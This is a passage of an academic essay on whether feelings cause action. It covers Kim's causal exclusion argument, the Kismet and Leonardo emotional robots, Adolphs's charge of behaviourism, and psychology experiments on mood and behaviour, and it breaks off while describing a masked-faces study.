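The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim posed a problem for anyone who believes that feelings depend entirely on the brain and also cause action. He developed it from the late 1980s and gave a well-known statement of it in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). The example of a woman who runs from a dog illustrates the problem.

1. Her feeling of fear depends on a state of her brain but is not the same thing as that state.
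2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. Her running is a physical event, and her brain state, together with the rest of her body, is enough to bring it about.
3. An event that already has a sufficient cause has no further, separate cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two marksmen hit a man at once and either bullet would have killed him.
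4. Running away in fear is not a case like that of the two marksmen.
5. Therefore the brain state causes her running and the feeling does not.

Kim extended the argument to the effects of feelings on other mental states. He argued that a fear can cause a later worry only by causing the brain state on which the worry depends, and that brain state already has a physical cause.

The argument also threatens one version of functionalism. Role functionalists take fear to be the general condition of having some state that fills fear's role. Realizer functionalists, including Lewis, take fear to be the particular state that fills the role, which in people is presumably neural. By Kim's reasoning, the general condition causes nothing, because it is distinct from the neural state. An inner state still causes the woman to run, but role functionalists cannot simply call that state fear.

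Many philosophers reject step 3. Some hold that to cause something is to make a difference to whether it happens. The woman would not have run if she had not been afraid, so on this view her fear caused her to run. But a by-product can appear to pass the same test. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, yet barometers do not cause storms.

Stephen Yablo (1992) compared the mental and the physical to red and scarlet. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's redness explains the peck better than its exact shade does, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and nobody thinks the two compete. Likewise, the woman would have run even if her fear had involved a slightly different pattern of firing neurons. This defence of emotion states is attractive, but it covers feelings only if the brain state guarantees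 the feeling as scarlet guarantees red, and anyone who shares Jackson's view of Mary will doubt that it does.

### If the feeling is the brain state

Identity theorists reject step 1. In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Lewis thought that functional definitions would one day let scientists deduce such identities. For fear, the deduction would run:

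1. Fear is the state that fills role R, by the definition of fear.
2. Neural state N is the state that fills role R, as physiologists discover.
3. Therefore fear is neural state N.

If the feeling of fear is the neural state N, the feeling makes the woman run because N makes her run, and no separate neural cause competes with it. This is the most direct way to give feelings causal power without adding anything to physics. Lewis accepted that different neural states might fill the role in different species, so that fear in a person and fear in an octopus could be different physical states. Many functionalists dislike this result because they want to say that the two animals share something when both are afraid. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist.

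Max Black raised a harder objection, which Smart reported in 1959. A thing can have several properties, and not all of them affect what it does. A red brick breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, and its colour makes no difference. Even if fear is a brain state, that state may make someone run because of its electrical properties, while its felt quality contributes nothing. To answer this, the identity theorist has to say that the felt quality is itself a physical or functional property. David Chalmers (1996) argued that it cannot be, because we can conceive of a "zombie", an exact physical copy of a person with no experience at all. His opponents reply that we can conceive of impossible things, as when someone who knows no chemistry imagines water that is not H₂O.

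Experiments cannot easily settle this dispute. Suppose a drug removes people's feeling of fear and they stop running away. An identity theorist will say that the drug removed a cause of running. An epiphenomenalist will say that it removed a brain state that had been causing both the running and the feeling. Both theories predict the same result from every drug, injury or electrode. Experimenters can still find out whether the brain processes that accompany felt emotion have effects that unfelt emotion states lack. If those processes have no such effects, there is little reason, on any of these theories, to think that feelings play a role in action.

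The table gives the usual answer from each camp, though individual philosophers often differ from it.

| Position | Are there inner emotional causes of action? | Does the feeling do causal work? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Not in its explanations: Skinner thought science could leave inner states out, and Ryle took most emotion words to describe dispositions | No for the later Skinner; Watson took no position in 1913 |
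| Functionalism | Yes, the states that fill the emotional roles | Undecided: yes if the feeling is, or is part of, what fills the role |
| Identity theory | Yes, brain states | Yes, because the feeling is a brain state |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes, brain states | No |

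## Emotional robots and Adolphs's charge of behaviourism, 1997 to 2005

While philosophers argued over imaginary machines, engineers had begun to build machines with inner states modelled on human emotions. In 1997 Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Affective Computing*, which gave the field its name. The engineers' motive was largely practical. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) cited research by Reeves and Nass in which people, including computer experts, generally treated computers as they might treat other people. If people do this, a robot whose face they can read should be easier to work with and, in time, to teach.

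### How Kismet chose what to do

Cynthia Breazeal had already built such a robot, Kismet, and described it in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000). Kismet was only a metal head, about one and a half times the size of an adult's. It had 21 independent movements, 15 for the eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears, and six for aiming the eyes and head. It saw through four cameras. Breazeal modelled its interactions with people on those between an infant and a parent, so it babbled instead of speaking.

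Kismet had drives to engage people, to engage toys and, now and then, to rest. Each drive was a process in the program that grew stronger with time unless something satisfied it, much as hunger grows until an animal eats. The active drive set the robot's current goal.

Cameron Hamilton's master's thesis, *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions* (2014), describes how the rest of Kismet's system processed a toy. The software first measured the object's size, colour and movement, and checked whether the colour fell within the range of human skin. It used these features to class the object as a person or a toy. A bright Elmo puppet about a foot tall was easy to class as a toy. The software then classed the toy as desired, undesired or threatening, depending on both the toy and the active drive.

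The next step was an *appraisal*, which is an evaluation, conscious or not, of what an event means for an agent's needs and goals. Kismet's appraisals were scores on three scales. Arousal measured how stimulating the object was, valence measured how favourable or unfavourable it was, and stance indicated whether to approach it or withdraw. The net scores then triggered what Breazeal called an emotive state. Hamilton's three cases show how the same toy could produce different states.

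| Event | Class | Arousal | Valence | Stance | Emotive state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright toy moves slowly while the drive for toys is active | Desired | Fairly high | Positive | Approach | Happiness |
| Someone offers a toy while the drive to rest is active | Undesired | Lower | Negative | Withdraw | Disgust |
| Someone pushes a toy up against the cameras | Threatening | High | Low | Withdraw | Fear |

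Each of Kismet's possible actions then received activation from the active drive and from the emotive state, and the robot performed the action with the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kismet has gone a long time without a toy, so the drive for toys gives 5 points to playing and none to drawing back. If someone thrusts a toy at the cameras, the fear state gives 8 points to drawing back, and the robot draws back. If the person then moves the toy away and brings it up slowly, the fear state gives drawing back only 2 points, and the robot plays.

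The same three scores controlled the face. Breazeal placed nine basic expressions at different points in a space whose dimensions were arousal, valence and stance, and the program blended the expressions nearest to the current scores. As arousal rose, the ears went up and the eyes and mouth opened wider; as it fell, the ears sank and the eyes closed. People who saw Kismet's frightened face typically backed away, which removed the threat. Breazeal (2002) describes such expressions as a way for the robot to regulate how aggressively people stimulate it with toys and gestures.

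In her 2003 paper, Breazeal was careful to put "emotion" in quotation marks where she meant an analogy with animals or people, and to use a separate typeface for the processes in Kismet's program. Hamilton goes further and argues that Kismet has emotions, but he agrees that it has no feelings.

Kismet had something close to an emotion state, which linked several kinds of event to several kinds of response and was clearly a cause of what the robot did. Skinner had complained that scientists rarely have independent information about an inner condition and cannot change it directly, but a programmer can read Kismet's arousal score from the running program and overwrite it. Someone could still try to predict the robot's behaviour from its history alone, as Skinner would have wished, but there would be little point when the current scores are available. Kismet cannot help show whether feelings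 cause action, since it presumably has no feelings to remove or restore.

### Emotion on the face and emotion in control

Kismet's fear state both showed on its face and changed its choice of action. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), based their account of robot emotion on the distinction between these roles. External emotion is expression, which helps agents communicate and coordinate. Internal emotion organises behaviour by affecting what an agent does, attends to and learns. The two evolved together in animals, but an engineer can build either without the other. A tutoring program may smile after every right answer without having an inner state that alters its teaching, and a robot that works alone may need a way to switch priorities but not a face.

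Michael Arbib and Jean-Marc Fellous wanted an account of emotion's internal role that would not depend on having nerves or hormones. They drew on an older model of the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, as a stack of modules that receive different inputs. The modules compete and cooperate until they settle on a general mode, such as feeding or fleeing, and the animal then picks an act within that mode. A fleeing cat must still choose whether to climb a tree or go around it, and whether to take its mouse along or leave it. Settling the mode first is usually more efficient than weighing every possible act, but it can rule out the best act before the cat has considered it.

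Arbib and Fellous suggested that a robot's motivations might be biases towards one group of strategies over another, and that its emotions might be the way those biases interact with slower and subtler calculation. On this account, emotions can do harm. A driver gains nothing by getting angry in a traffic jam, and a robot could similarly commit to a mode of behaviour before checking whether it suited the situation. It could also fail to act at all, as people do when worry stops them.

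They also asked what makes emotional signals distinctive. A scream conveys almost nothing about the cause of the alarm, but has a large effect on everyone who hears it. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin work similarly in the brain. A few small groups of cells release them widely, and they change the way many other cells respond. A robot's designers could imitate this with a signal sent throughout the control system that has different effects in different parts.

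None of this required a view about feelings. Arbib and Fellous set them aside because they saw "no criterion" for saying that a robot has any. Watson had objected to introspection in 1913 on rather similar grounds, but he told psychologists to study behaviour, whereas Arbib and Fellous turned to mechanisms inside the agent. Fellous (2004) proposed that researchers would do better to study what emotions do than what they are, and concluded that robots could have emotions in that functional sense.

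Fellous and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux applied this approach to fear in a chapter of *Who Needs Emotions?* (Oxford University Press, 2005), a collection that Fellous edited with Arbib. According to Hamilton, they wanted emotion research to concentrate on well-defined brain circuits, with fear as the best example. The method was fear conditioning, which pairs a tone with a shock, much as Estes and Skinner had done. Instead of lever presses, Fellous and LeDoux described measurements of freezing, blood pressure, stress hormones and activity in the circuits themselves. LeDoux's studies had given a central role to the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain that coordinates fear responses partly through signals to the brainstem. Fellous and LeDoux argued that a better map of these circuits could show engineers how to build a "fearful" robot.

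A neuroscientist writing in Nautilus recalls treating emotions as "essentially non-conscious brain states" in research on animals since the mid-1980s. The writer presents this as a third option, alongside studying only objective responses and putting feelings first. The objection to studying only objective responses is that it ignores the conscious feeling, which most people would call the essence of an emotion. The same objection applies to the third option, at least if its followers claim to have explained everything about emotion.

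### Adolphs's argument

The charge of behaviourism comes from *Could a Robot Have Emotions?* (2005), Ralph Adolphs's chapter in the same book. This account of his argument relies on Hamilton, who gives page numbers and several quotations but paraphrases the charge. The argument has the following steps.

1. Anyone who leaves conscious experience out of the components of an emotional robot is committed to a behaviourist account of emotion.
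2. A strictly behaviourist account gives feelings no causal power over which action an agent selects.
3. But feelings serve two functions. They let an agent monitor its own emotional state, so that it can act to regulate it, and they let it understand the emotions of others.
4. Feelings could not serve these functions if they had no effect on what the agent does.
5. Therefore feelings do have causal power over action, and an account that leaves them out fails.

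Hamilton does not mention step 4, but the argument needs it. That step is hard to dispute, as the problem with Jackson's idle feelings showed.

Hamilton illustrates the monitoring function with a person who registers disgust at the smell of fish and then consciously avoids eating it. The proposed *empathy function* of feelings is to help us understand another person's emotion by having a similar state ourselves. In Hamilton's example, Gerry makes a comment about Annette, and she furrows her brow and clenches her fists. Gerry simulates her bodily state in himself, recognises that she is angry and can adjust what he says next.

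Adolphs described feeling as the part of conscious emotional experience that informs us about the condition of our own body and, through that, often about someone else's. This makes premise 3 easier to accept than it should be. If a feeling is defined as whatever makes us aware of our bodily state, then feelings inform us about that state by definition. The premise still needs evidence that the conscious experience itself informs us, rather than a brain process that registers a racing heart whether or not the person feels it.

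Adolphs also pointed out that an angry man may curse, throw a punch or seethe in his bedroom, and that someone in tears may have lost a pet or won the lottery. He concluded that, without feelings, we would have little way of telling which emotion had produced a given behaviour. He also wrote that "Behavior, physiological response, and feeling causally affect one another", and that none of them alone is the emotion. The causal claim directly contradicts epiphenomenalism, but Hamilton reports it only as an assertion, and its support has to come from the functions in premise 3.

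Adolphs did not rule out robots with feelings, but he thought that such a robot would have to copy the relevant inner details of a person, at a level coarser than organic molecules. He conceded that nobody yet knew which details those were. He suggested a mechanism that keeps a model of the agent itself, updates it with new information and makes it available to the rest of the agent's thinking. An engineer could try to build that, but a list of what the mechanism does would not settle whether the result feels anything. Block had raised the same question about his nation of messengers.

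Adolphs allowed that a robot without feelings could have emotions "in a narrow sense", but he expected such machines to be "rather limited and susceptible to breakdown of various kinds". Hamilton takes him to mean that the designers build in the emotional behaviour piece by piece, so the robot will sooner or later meet a situation they did not foresee, and its response will show that it has no feelings.

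In his own chapter of the book, Arbib also doubted that robots feel, but his reason did not depend on a charge of behaviourism. He accepted that robots may appraise events but thought they lack the "heat" of emotion. In people, he thought, this heat comes from a body that evolved to feed, fight, flee and reproduce, whereas robots run on a power supply and are built in factories.

### Is it behaviourism to leave feelings out?

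Hamilton rejects premise 1. Adolphs had written that Fellous, LeDoux and like-minded researchers, such as the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, define emotion as "behavior without conscious experience". Hamilton calls this a mischaracterisation. These researchers explain a rat's freezing by activity in its amygdala and the pathways from there to the brainstem, and they regard emotions as largely unconscious processes in such circuits. A behaviourist would refuse to appeal to inner states and would explain the freezing by the rat's past encounters with tones and shocks.

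This reply is right about the neuroscientists, and Kismet's designers can use it too. The robot's actions depended on its drives and appraisal scores as well as on the toy, and Breazeal repeatedly referred to inner states when explaining its behaviour. The charge is fairer against the smiling tutor, whose emotion consists only of outward expression. A builder who said that being pleased is nothing more than smiling would be a behaviourist of the kind who defines emotion by behaviour.

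Adolphs could use "behaviourism" in a looser sense, to cover every account that explains emotion without mentioning experience. Fellous and LeDoux do follow half of Watson's rule, since they exclude consciousness from their explanations but allow inner causes. Block, too, had called functionalism a new version of behaviourism. In this looser sense, premise 1 is true by definition.

But premise 2 is then false. A functionalist leaves experience out of the definition of fear, but may still hold that in people the feeling is part of what fills the role and so has causal power. An identity theorist who builds robots is in the same position. The argument needs a single sense of "behaviourism" that makes both premises true, but the strict sense makes only premise 2 true and the loose sense only premise 1.

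Adolphs, at least in Hamilton's report, also moves too quickly from robots to people. Leaving feelings out of a robot does not commit an engineer to any theory about what feelings do in people. She might think they matter enormously to human action and leave them out because nobody knows how to put them in.

Hamilton argues that we don't need feelings to tell one emotion from another, because observers can combine behaviour with facial expression and physiology. He cites evidence that adrenaline is more prominent in fear and noradrenaline in anger, and that different brain areas are most active in each. This evidence is weaker than he suggests. He admits in a footnote that studies have also linked the amygdala, his marker for fear, to anger. Earlier in the thesis he describes a 1962 experiment by Schachter and Singer, in which people injected with adrenaline tended to report anger or happiness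 depending on how an actor in the room behaved. If the same injection can precede either report, bodily arousal alone is a poor guide to the emotion.

Still, feelings would not solve the problem for an outside observer, who has access only to what a person says about them, and people can be wrong about themselves. Hamilton cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the option a person had just chosen for another. Most people did not notice and went on to give reasons for a choice they had never made. The choices were about faces, jam and tea, so the experiments show little about whether someone can mistake terror for joy, but they count against treating introspective reports as a final authority. This difficulty hardly arises for a robot, because its designers can look up which state produced the movement.

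Adolphs's examples are therefore a good objection to defining anger as a list of angry acts, but a much weaker one to defining it as an inner state with typical causes and effects, since one such state can lead to a curse, a punch or silent seething. Ryle and Skinner had their own answers to the variety of angry behaviour, but Fellous and LeDoux need no special answer, because an inner circuit can have different effects on different occasions.

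### Serving a function and being necessary for it

In his second reply, Hamilton accepts, for the sake of argument, that feelings serve the monitoring function in people, but he denies that an agent must therefore have feelings to reach its goals or stay in a good state. Kismet, for example, turns away from a toy and gets its rest without conscious deliberation. Hamilton similarly points out that a human chess player may recall a similar position from an earlier game, while a computer searches through possible moves, and both can play well.

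This reply relies on the distinction between serving a function and being necessary for it. A feeling serves a function in an agent if it helps to bring about an effect in that agent. It is necessary for the function if no agent could bring about the effect without it. Kidneys serve the function of cleaning the blood, but a dialysis machine can also do this, so kidneys are not necessary for it. There is also a weaker kind of necessity. Before dialysis, a person whose kidneys failed would die, because the human body has no other organ that can do the job. Feelings might be necessary in this way for people but not for robots.

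Hamilton's reply is a sound objection to the conclusion about robots. It does not show that feelings have no effects in people, and he does not claim that it does. The fact that dialysis machines can clean blood is no evidence that kidneys do not. Someone who accepts his whole reply can still believe that the woman refuses the fish partly because of how disgusting it smells to her.

Kismet is also a poor example of monitoring without feeling. In monitoring, as Adolphs described it, an agent finds out what emotional state it is in and then does something about it. Kismet's fear score changed its face and its choice of action, but Hamilton described no part of the program that monitored the fear itself, detected that it had lasted too long and tried to reduce it. People did much of the regulating when they backed away. Kismet was more like a baby whose crying brings a parent than an adult who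 notices that she is panicking and leaves the room.

Arbib and Fellous summarise a better candidate, a design by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Sloman divides an agent's processes into three layers. The reactive layer responds at once, and the deliberative layer compares possible courses of action. The third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors, categorises and evaluates the agent's own inner processes and can change them. The outline does not mention experience. But it is only an outline, not a working robot, and some theorists would expect feelings to arise with the third layer. In a rival scheme that Arbib and Fellous also describe, Andrew Ortony and his colleagues place both consciousness and full-fledged emotions at the top level.

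Hamilton's example for the empathy function is Leonardo, a later robot from Breazeal's group with a body, arms and hands. Leonardo learned to match a person's facial features to its own while the person imitated its expressions. It could then copy the person's face by blending its seven basic expressions. The copied expression activated the matching emotive state in the robot, and the program attributed that state to the person. If someone smiled, Leonardo formed a smile, which activated the state its makers called happiness, and the program attributed happiness to the person.

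Leonardo follows the procedure that Adolphs ascribed to people, though Hamilton says the robot has no feelings. It shows that an agent can use its own emotion state as a model of someone else's without feeling that state. How much the robot understands is debatable, since it could misread anyone who smiled out of politeness. It also does not show that people empathise this way. A person might need the feeling, or might simulate the other's state without feeling it, and we can find out which only by experimenting on people.

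Adolphs's prediction of breakdowns needs the same caution. Kismet could recognise only faces and toys, and it responded to tone of voice but not to the meaning of words. But these limits came from the categories its designers had given it, and there is no sign that a feeling of fear would have helped it recognise a dog. Supporting Adolphs would require comparing machines that are alike in knowledge and flexibility but differ in whether they feel, and Arbib and Fellous had pointed out that we have no criterion for telling which machines feel. People also break down, including Skinner's man with the phobia of dead birds, who presumably felt a great deal.

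### The complaint about feelings alone

The charge is stronger without the word "behaviourism". It then becomes the claim that feelings help to cause human action through monitoring and empathy, so an account of human emotion that leaves them out is incomplete. This version avoids both of Hamilton's replies because it includes no accusation that anyone ignores inner causes and no claim about what every possible agent must have.

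The restated charge is also less serious. Fellous and LeDoux set feelings aside because they thought them too poorly understood to study, which is a decision about where to start. They could accept the charge and answer that their account is unfinished, as most of neuroscience is. The charge would count against someone who said that the circuits for freezing and stress hormones are all there is to human fear, or that feelings make no difference to what people do. Adolphs later moved much closer to the position he had criticised, when he and Andler set conscious experience aside in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*.

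Adolphs and Hamilton disagree less about robots than the word "behaviourism" suggests. Adolphs allows that a machine without feelings could have emotions in a narrow sense, and Hamilton says that Kismet has emotions that fall short of human ones. Hamilton bases his stronger-sounding conclusion on a definition by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who divides emotion into five components: appraisal, bodily changes, tendencies to act, expression and feeling. On this definition, an episode can count as an emotion if most of the components change together in response to a significant event. Hamilton credits Kismet with the first four. But he counts the movements of its ears, eyes, mouth and neck as bodily changes, as expressions and as evidence of tendencies to act, so the evidence for three of the four components comes largely from the same motors. A stricter judge might credit the robot with two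 or three. The definition also makes feeling optional, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that feeling is essential to emotion.

Whether to call Kismet emotional is thus partly a choice about a word, but the restated complaint depends on a fact about people. Suppose that someone's heart races before a speech and she decides to breathe slowly. Her conscious fear may have made her realise that she needed to calm down. Or her brain may have registered the racing heart and started the slow breathing by a route that would have worked just as well if she had felt nothing. The feeling has causal power only in the first case, but both cases involve an inner cause and fit everything that Fellous and LeDoux measured in frightened animals.

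## Experiments on whether feelings regulate action

If a nervous speaker breathes slowly because she feels her fear, what she believes about the feeling should affect what she does. She may not bother with the breathing if she is told that her heart is racing because of the coffee she just drank, and she has no reason to try it if she is convinced that nothing can calm her for the next hour. If her feelings play no part, neither remark should make much difference. Psychologists had been running both kinds of experiment since the early 1980s, long before Adolphs argued from the premise that people use feelings to monitor themselves.

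### Blaming a mood on the room or the weather

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and that they can mistake a mood caused by something else for that feeling. They reported two experiments on this idea in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983). Their later paper, *Mood as Information* (2003), describes how they set up the experiments.

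In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproof room. Schwarz and Clore told some of them that previous students had felt tense and depressed there, told others that previous students had felt elated, and told the rest nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, supposedly to fill the time during a study of memory for sounds, and answered questions about life satisfaction.

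A sad mood might make people less satisfied with their lives by bringing other sad memories to mind. If so, students who had just relived a sad event should have been less satisfied whatever they believed about the room. But if they were treating the mood as evidence of how well their lives were going, having another explanation for it should have weakened its effect. The students who could blame the room for their sadness did not rate their lives any worse. Those who felt sad despite expecting the room to cheer them up rated their lives lower still.

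In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned students either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. She first asked some students in passing how the weather was, told others that the study concerned weather and mood, and did not mention the weather to the rest. Students who heard nothing about the weather were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, but asking about the weather was enough to remove the difference. An outside explanation did not affect people in a good mood in either experiment. Schwarz and Clore thought that people look harder for the causes of bad moods than of good ones.

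The students were presumably just as gloomy whether or not the interviewer mentioned the rain, so these results suggest that gloom affects a judgement through how a person interprets the feeling. The monitoring function requires this, though rating one's life is only a small step towards doing anything about it. Schwarz and Clore also limited the idea mainly to moods, which have no obvious object, whereas emotions usually do. The woman with the spoiled fish knows what disgusts her, so she is unlikely to conclude that her life is going badly.

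### The weather effect in larger samples

The weather result became one of the most cited findings in social psychology, but it has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, pointed out how large the original effect was. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while the gap in life satisfaction between people who have married in the past year and people who have lost a spouse is about 1.5 points. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched weather records to some 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and reported robust evidence that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Simonsohn judged the effect in their data to be basically zero. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a sample that large can reveal a reliable effect too small to matter. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked at about a million Americans and found no systematic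 effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

Schwarz objected, in an email that Simonsohn summarises, that the 1983 study was about people misattributing their moods and not about the weather. The objection is fair, because the large surveys did not measure mood, and nobody asked half of the respondents about the rain first. But Yap and colleagues tested the effect of mood directly in nine experiments, each with five to ten times as many participants as the originals, as described in Lucas (2018), *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. On average, changing people's mood shifted their life satisfaction by about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the older studies. If mood has so little effect on the judgement, then leading people to attribute their mood to something else can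 remove only a small effect.

The older results themselves gave reason for suspicion. The experiments averaged 11 people per group, which is enough to detect only very large effects. Lucas adds that a sad memory can lower life satisfaction only by first lowering mood, so its effect on satisfaction should equal its effect on mood multiplied by mood's effect on satisfaction. If the memory lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, satisfaction should fall by 0.3 standard deviations. The older studies reported falls of between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the usual effect of such memories on mood itself.

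More recent work supports the same conclusion. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers successfully put people in good or bad moods and then asked them about their working conditions, health and personality. The moods made little or no difference to the answers, with possible exceptions for negatively worded questions and for attitudes such as job satisfaction.

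People may still consult their feelings when they judge things, as Simonsohn allows. Life satisfaction is a poor test of this, since most people already know a good deal about their jobs, health and marriages, and a passing mood adds little to that knowledge. An experiment on the monitoring function should vary what people expect to feel after they act and, preferably, measure what they do.

### A pill to fix the mood

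In *Mood Influences on Helping* (1984), Gloria Manucia, Donald Baumann and Robert Cialdini reported an experiment on whether feelings regulate action. Earlier research had found that both sad and happy people sometimes help others more than people in a neutral mood do. Manucia and her colleagues proposed that sad people help in order to feel better, because doing a good deed is pleasant. They thought happy people's helpfulness was just a side effect of their mood, not an attempt to manage it.

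The experimenters put each participant in a happy, neutral or sad mood. They then used a placebo to convince half of the people in each mood that a drug had temporarily fixed their mood, so that ordinary events could not change it. The other half believed that their moods could still change. Everyone then had an opportunity to help. The table compares the sad and happy groups with people in a neutral mood.

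| Mood | Believed the mood could change | Believed the drug had fixed the mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | Helped more | Did not help more |
| Happy | Helped more | Helped more |

The emotional gain a person expects from helping is the difference between the mood she expects if she helps and the mood she expects if she does not. For a sad person who thinks a good deed would cheer her up, this gain is positive. If she believes a drug is keeping her mood from changing, the gain is zero. Any help she would have given to improve her mood should then disappear, while help she would have given for other reasons should remain, and this is what happened with the sad participants.

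Greater sympathy, the simplest rival explanation, doesn't account for the difference between the groups. The drug was inert, so the sad people in both groups were presumably about equally sad, and sympathy should have made both groups more helpful. The difference came from what they believed about their sadness. A more awkward possibility is that the story about the drug led people to blame the drug for their sadness and so ignore the feeling, as Schwarz and Clore's students did when they blamed the room. Even then, people's response to the sadness would depend on how they interpreted it.

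Monitoring explains only some emotional behaviour. The happy participants went on helping when they had no prospect of changing their mood, which looks more like a direct effect of happiness. Sadness does not always make people helpful either. It tends to do so when helping takes little effort and the sadness is not too strong. The first condition makes sense if sad people want relief, since a demanding favour could make them feel worse. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of emotions unrelated to the opportunity to help, describes their effects as inconsistent across studies.

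### Aggression as a cure for anger

Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) used the same kind of pill to study aggression. Many people believe in catharsis, the idea that venting anger gets rid of it. If angry people lash out because they expect to feel better, then those who believe in venting should lash out more, and a pill that freezes their mood should stop them.

In the first study, the researchers persuaded some participants that venting is good for them and then had someone criticise them insultingly. These participants responded more aggressively than a control group unless they had taken the mood-freezing pill. The second study gave similar results for people who habitually express their anger and so did not need persuading. The third and fourth used questionnaires, and the fifth repeated the main finding with more direct measures of whether people were trying to manage their feelings.

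*Anger Management*, published in In-Mind, describes an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that a pill would keep their emotional state unchanged for about an hour. The researchers conclude that angry people normally attack others because they expect the attack to remove their anger. On this view, aggression is like slow breathing before a speech, since both are attempts to relieve an unpleasant feeling.

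Acting aggressively seems to be a poor way to reduce hostility. In an early experiment, insulted people who then hammered nails were more hostile than those who did not, and later reviews have also concluded that venting does not reduce aggression. So people act on the feelings they expect, even when the expectation is wrong. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* (2022) proposes that players who are in a better mood after a violent game may mistake the improvement for a loss of aggressive feeling, which is one way the false expectation might persist. An agent that regulates itself by its feelings can evidently do so badly, a possibility that Adolphs's argument allows but does not discuss at length.

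These are better tests of the monitoring function than the weather study, because they measure behaviour and vary the belief that should matter. But they come from the laboratory tradition that Lucas criticises, and one team's later replication of its own result is only partly reassuring. Large independent replications would strengthen the case more than further variations on the pill.

### Feelings as feedback

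Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, propose a general theory that fits the mood-freezing results well. They distinguish two processes that people often group together. An *automatic affective response* is a quick reaction that something is good or bad, which may help to guide what a person is doing at the moment. A full conscious emotion is slower and affects behaviour mostly indirectly. They reject the popular view that an emotion's main function is to cause behaviour directly, as when fear makes someone flee and so saves her life.

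Suppose a man snaps at his daughter and feels guilty all evening. The guilt cannot undo the remark, but it makes him go over what happened and see what he should have done. The next time he is tired and she interrupts him, a faint twinge reminds him of that evening, and he doesn't snap. On the feedback theory, the guilt affected his behaviour because he learned from it, and the prospect of more guilt affects it now. He may never feel guilty about the second occasion, because he did nothing to cause it.

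The feedback theory answers an objection that goes back to Floyd Allport, who thought that felt fear comes too late to start the bodily reaction. A late feeling can still be useful, because its main effect is on the next occasion. The theory also resembles Skinner's account of learning from consequences, with the important difference that it counts feelings among those consequences. It therefore gives feelings the causal power that Adolphs wanted, but mostly through learning and anticipation, whereas he emphasised an agent's awareness of its present state.

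DeWall and colleagues compared the two views in a meta-analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016). Of the many tests of whether people's current emotions guided their behaviour or judgement, only 22 per cent gave a statistically significant result. Tests of anticipated emotions were rare, but 87 per cent of them were significant.

The difference is large, but counting significant results is a crude way to measure it. If current emotions had no effect, about 5 per cent of tests would still be significant by chance, so 22 per cent is some evidence of an effect. Small studies also miss real effects. If an emotion changed behaviour by a respectable 0.4 standard deviations, and each experiment compared two groups of 20 people, only about 23 per cent of the experiments would reach significance. The 87 per cent comes from a much smaller literature,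 in which a few unpublished failures would change the figure more. DeWall had also helped to develop the feedback theory, so he was not neutral.

Psychologists who think that emotions motivate action directly have a good reply, because by motivation they mean a readiness to act, which often produces no act. Nico Frijda argued in *The Emotions* (1986) that an emotion is a change in this readiness. A terrified soldier who stays at his post is ready to run, but an observer who counted only running would record no effect of fear. Experiments that measure whether angry people hit someone are therefore a poor test of whether anger gives them an urge to hit.

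The mood-freezing studies also give the direct view some support. A sad person who helps in order to cheer up is acting on an expected feeling, but she wants the change because she is sad now. In the notation above, her present sadness is why m₁ − m₀ is worth having. Her current and anticipated feelings both contribute to her helping, and it is hard to see how an experiment could attribute it to only one of them.

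Newer methods measure feelings and choices together. FeldmanHall and Heffner (2022), in *A Generalizable Framework for Assessing the Role of Emotion During Choice*, recommend combining precise ratings of emotion with mathematical models of people's choices. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021) had already done this in four studies, in which 1,016 participants decided whether to punish or forgive others. Participants rated how they expected to feel and then how they did feel. The gap between these ratings predicted their choices better than the gap between the reward they expected and the reward they got. Someone who feels worse than she expected about an unfair offer is especially likely to punish the person who made it. This suggests that current feelings matter when people choose, though mainly by comparison with the feelings they expected. Because the researchers measured these feelings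 rather than controlling them, the finding is weaker evidence of causation than a successful pill experiment.

### Emotion that nobody reports feeling

According to the feedback theory, quick reactions, which need not be conscious, guide much of our behaviour from moment to moment. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) aimed to show that such a reaction can change what people do without changing how they feel.

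Their 39 participants first rated how thirsty they were. They then classified neutral faces on a screen as male or female. Each face appeared for 400 milliseconds and masked a happy, neutral or angry face shown for 16 milliseconds just before it. When later asked to pick out the hidden faces, participants were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. After eight such trials, some participants rated their mood and arousal and then received a pitcher of a lemon-lime drink, while others received the drink first. They could pour and drink as much as they liked, and a concealed scale recorded the amounts.

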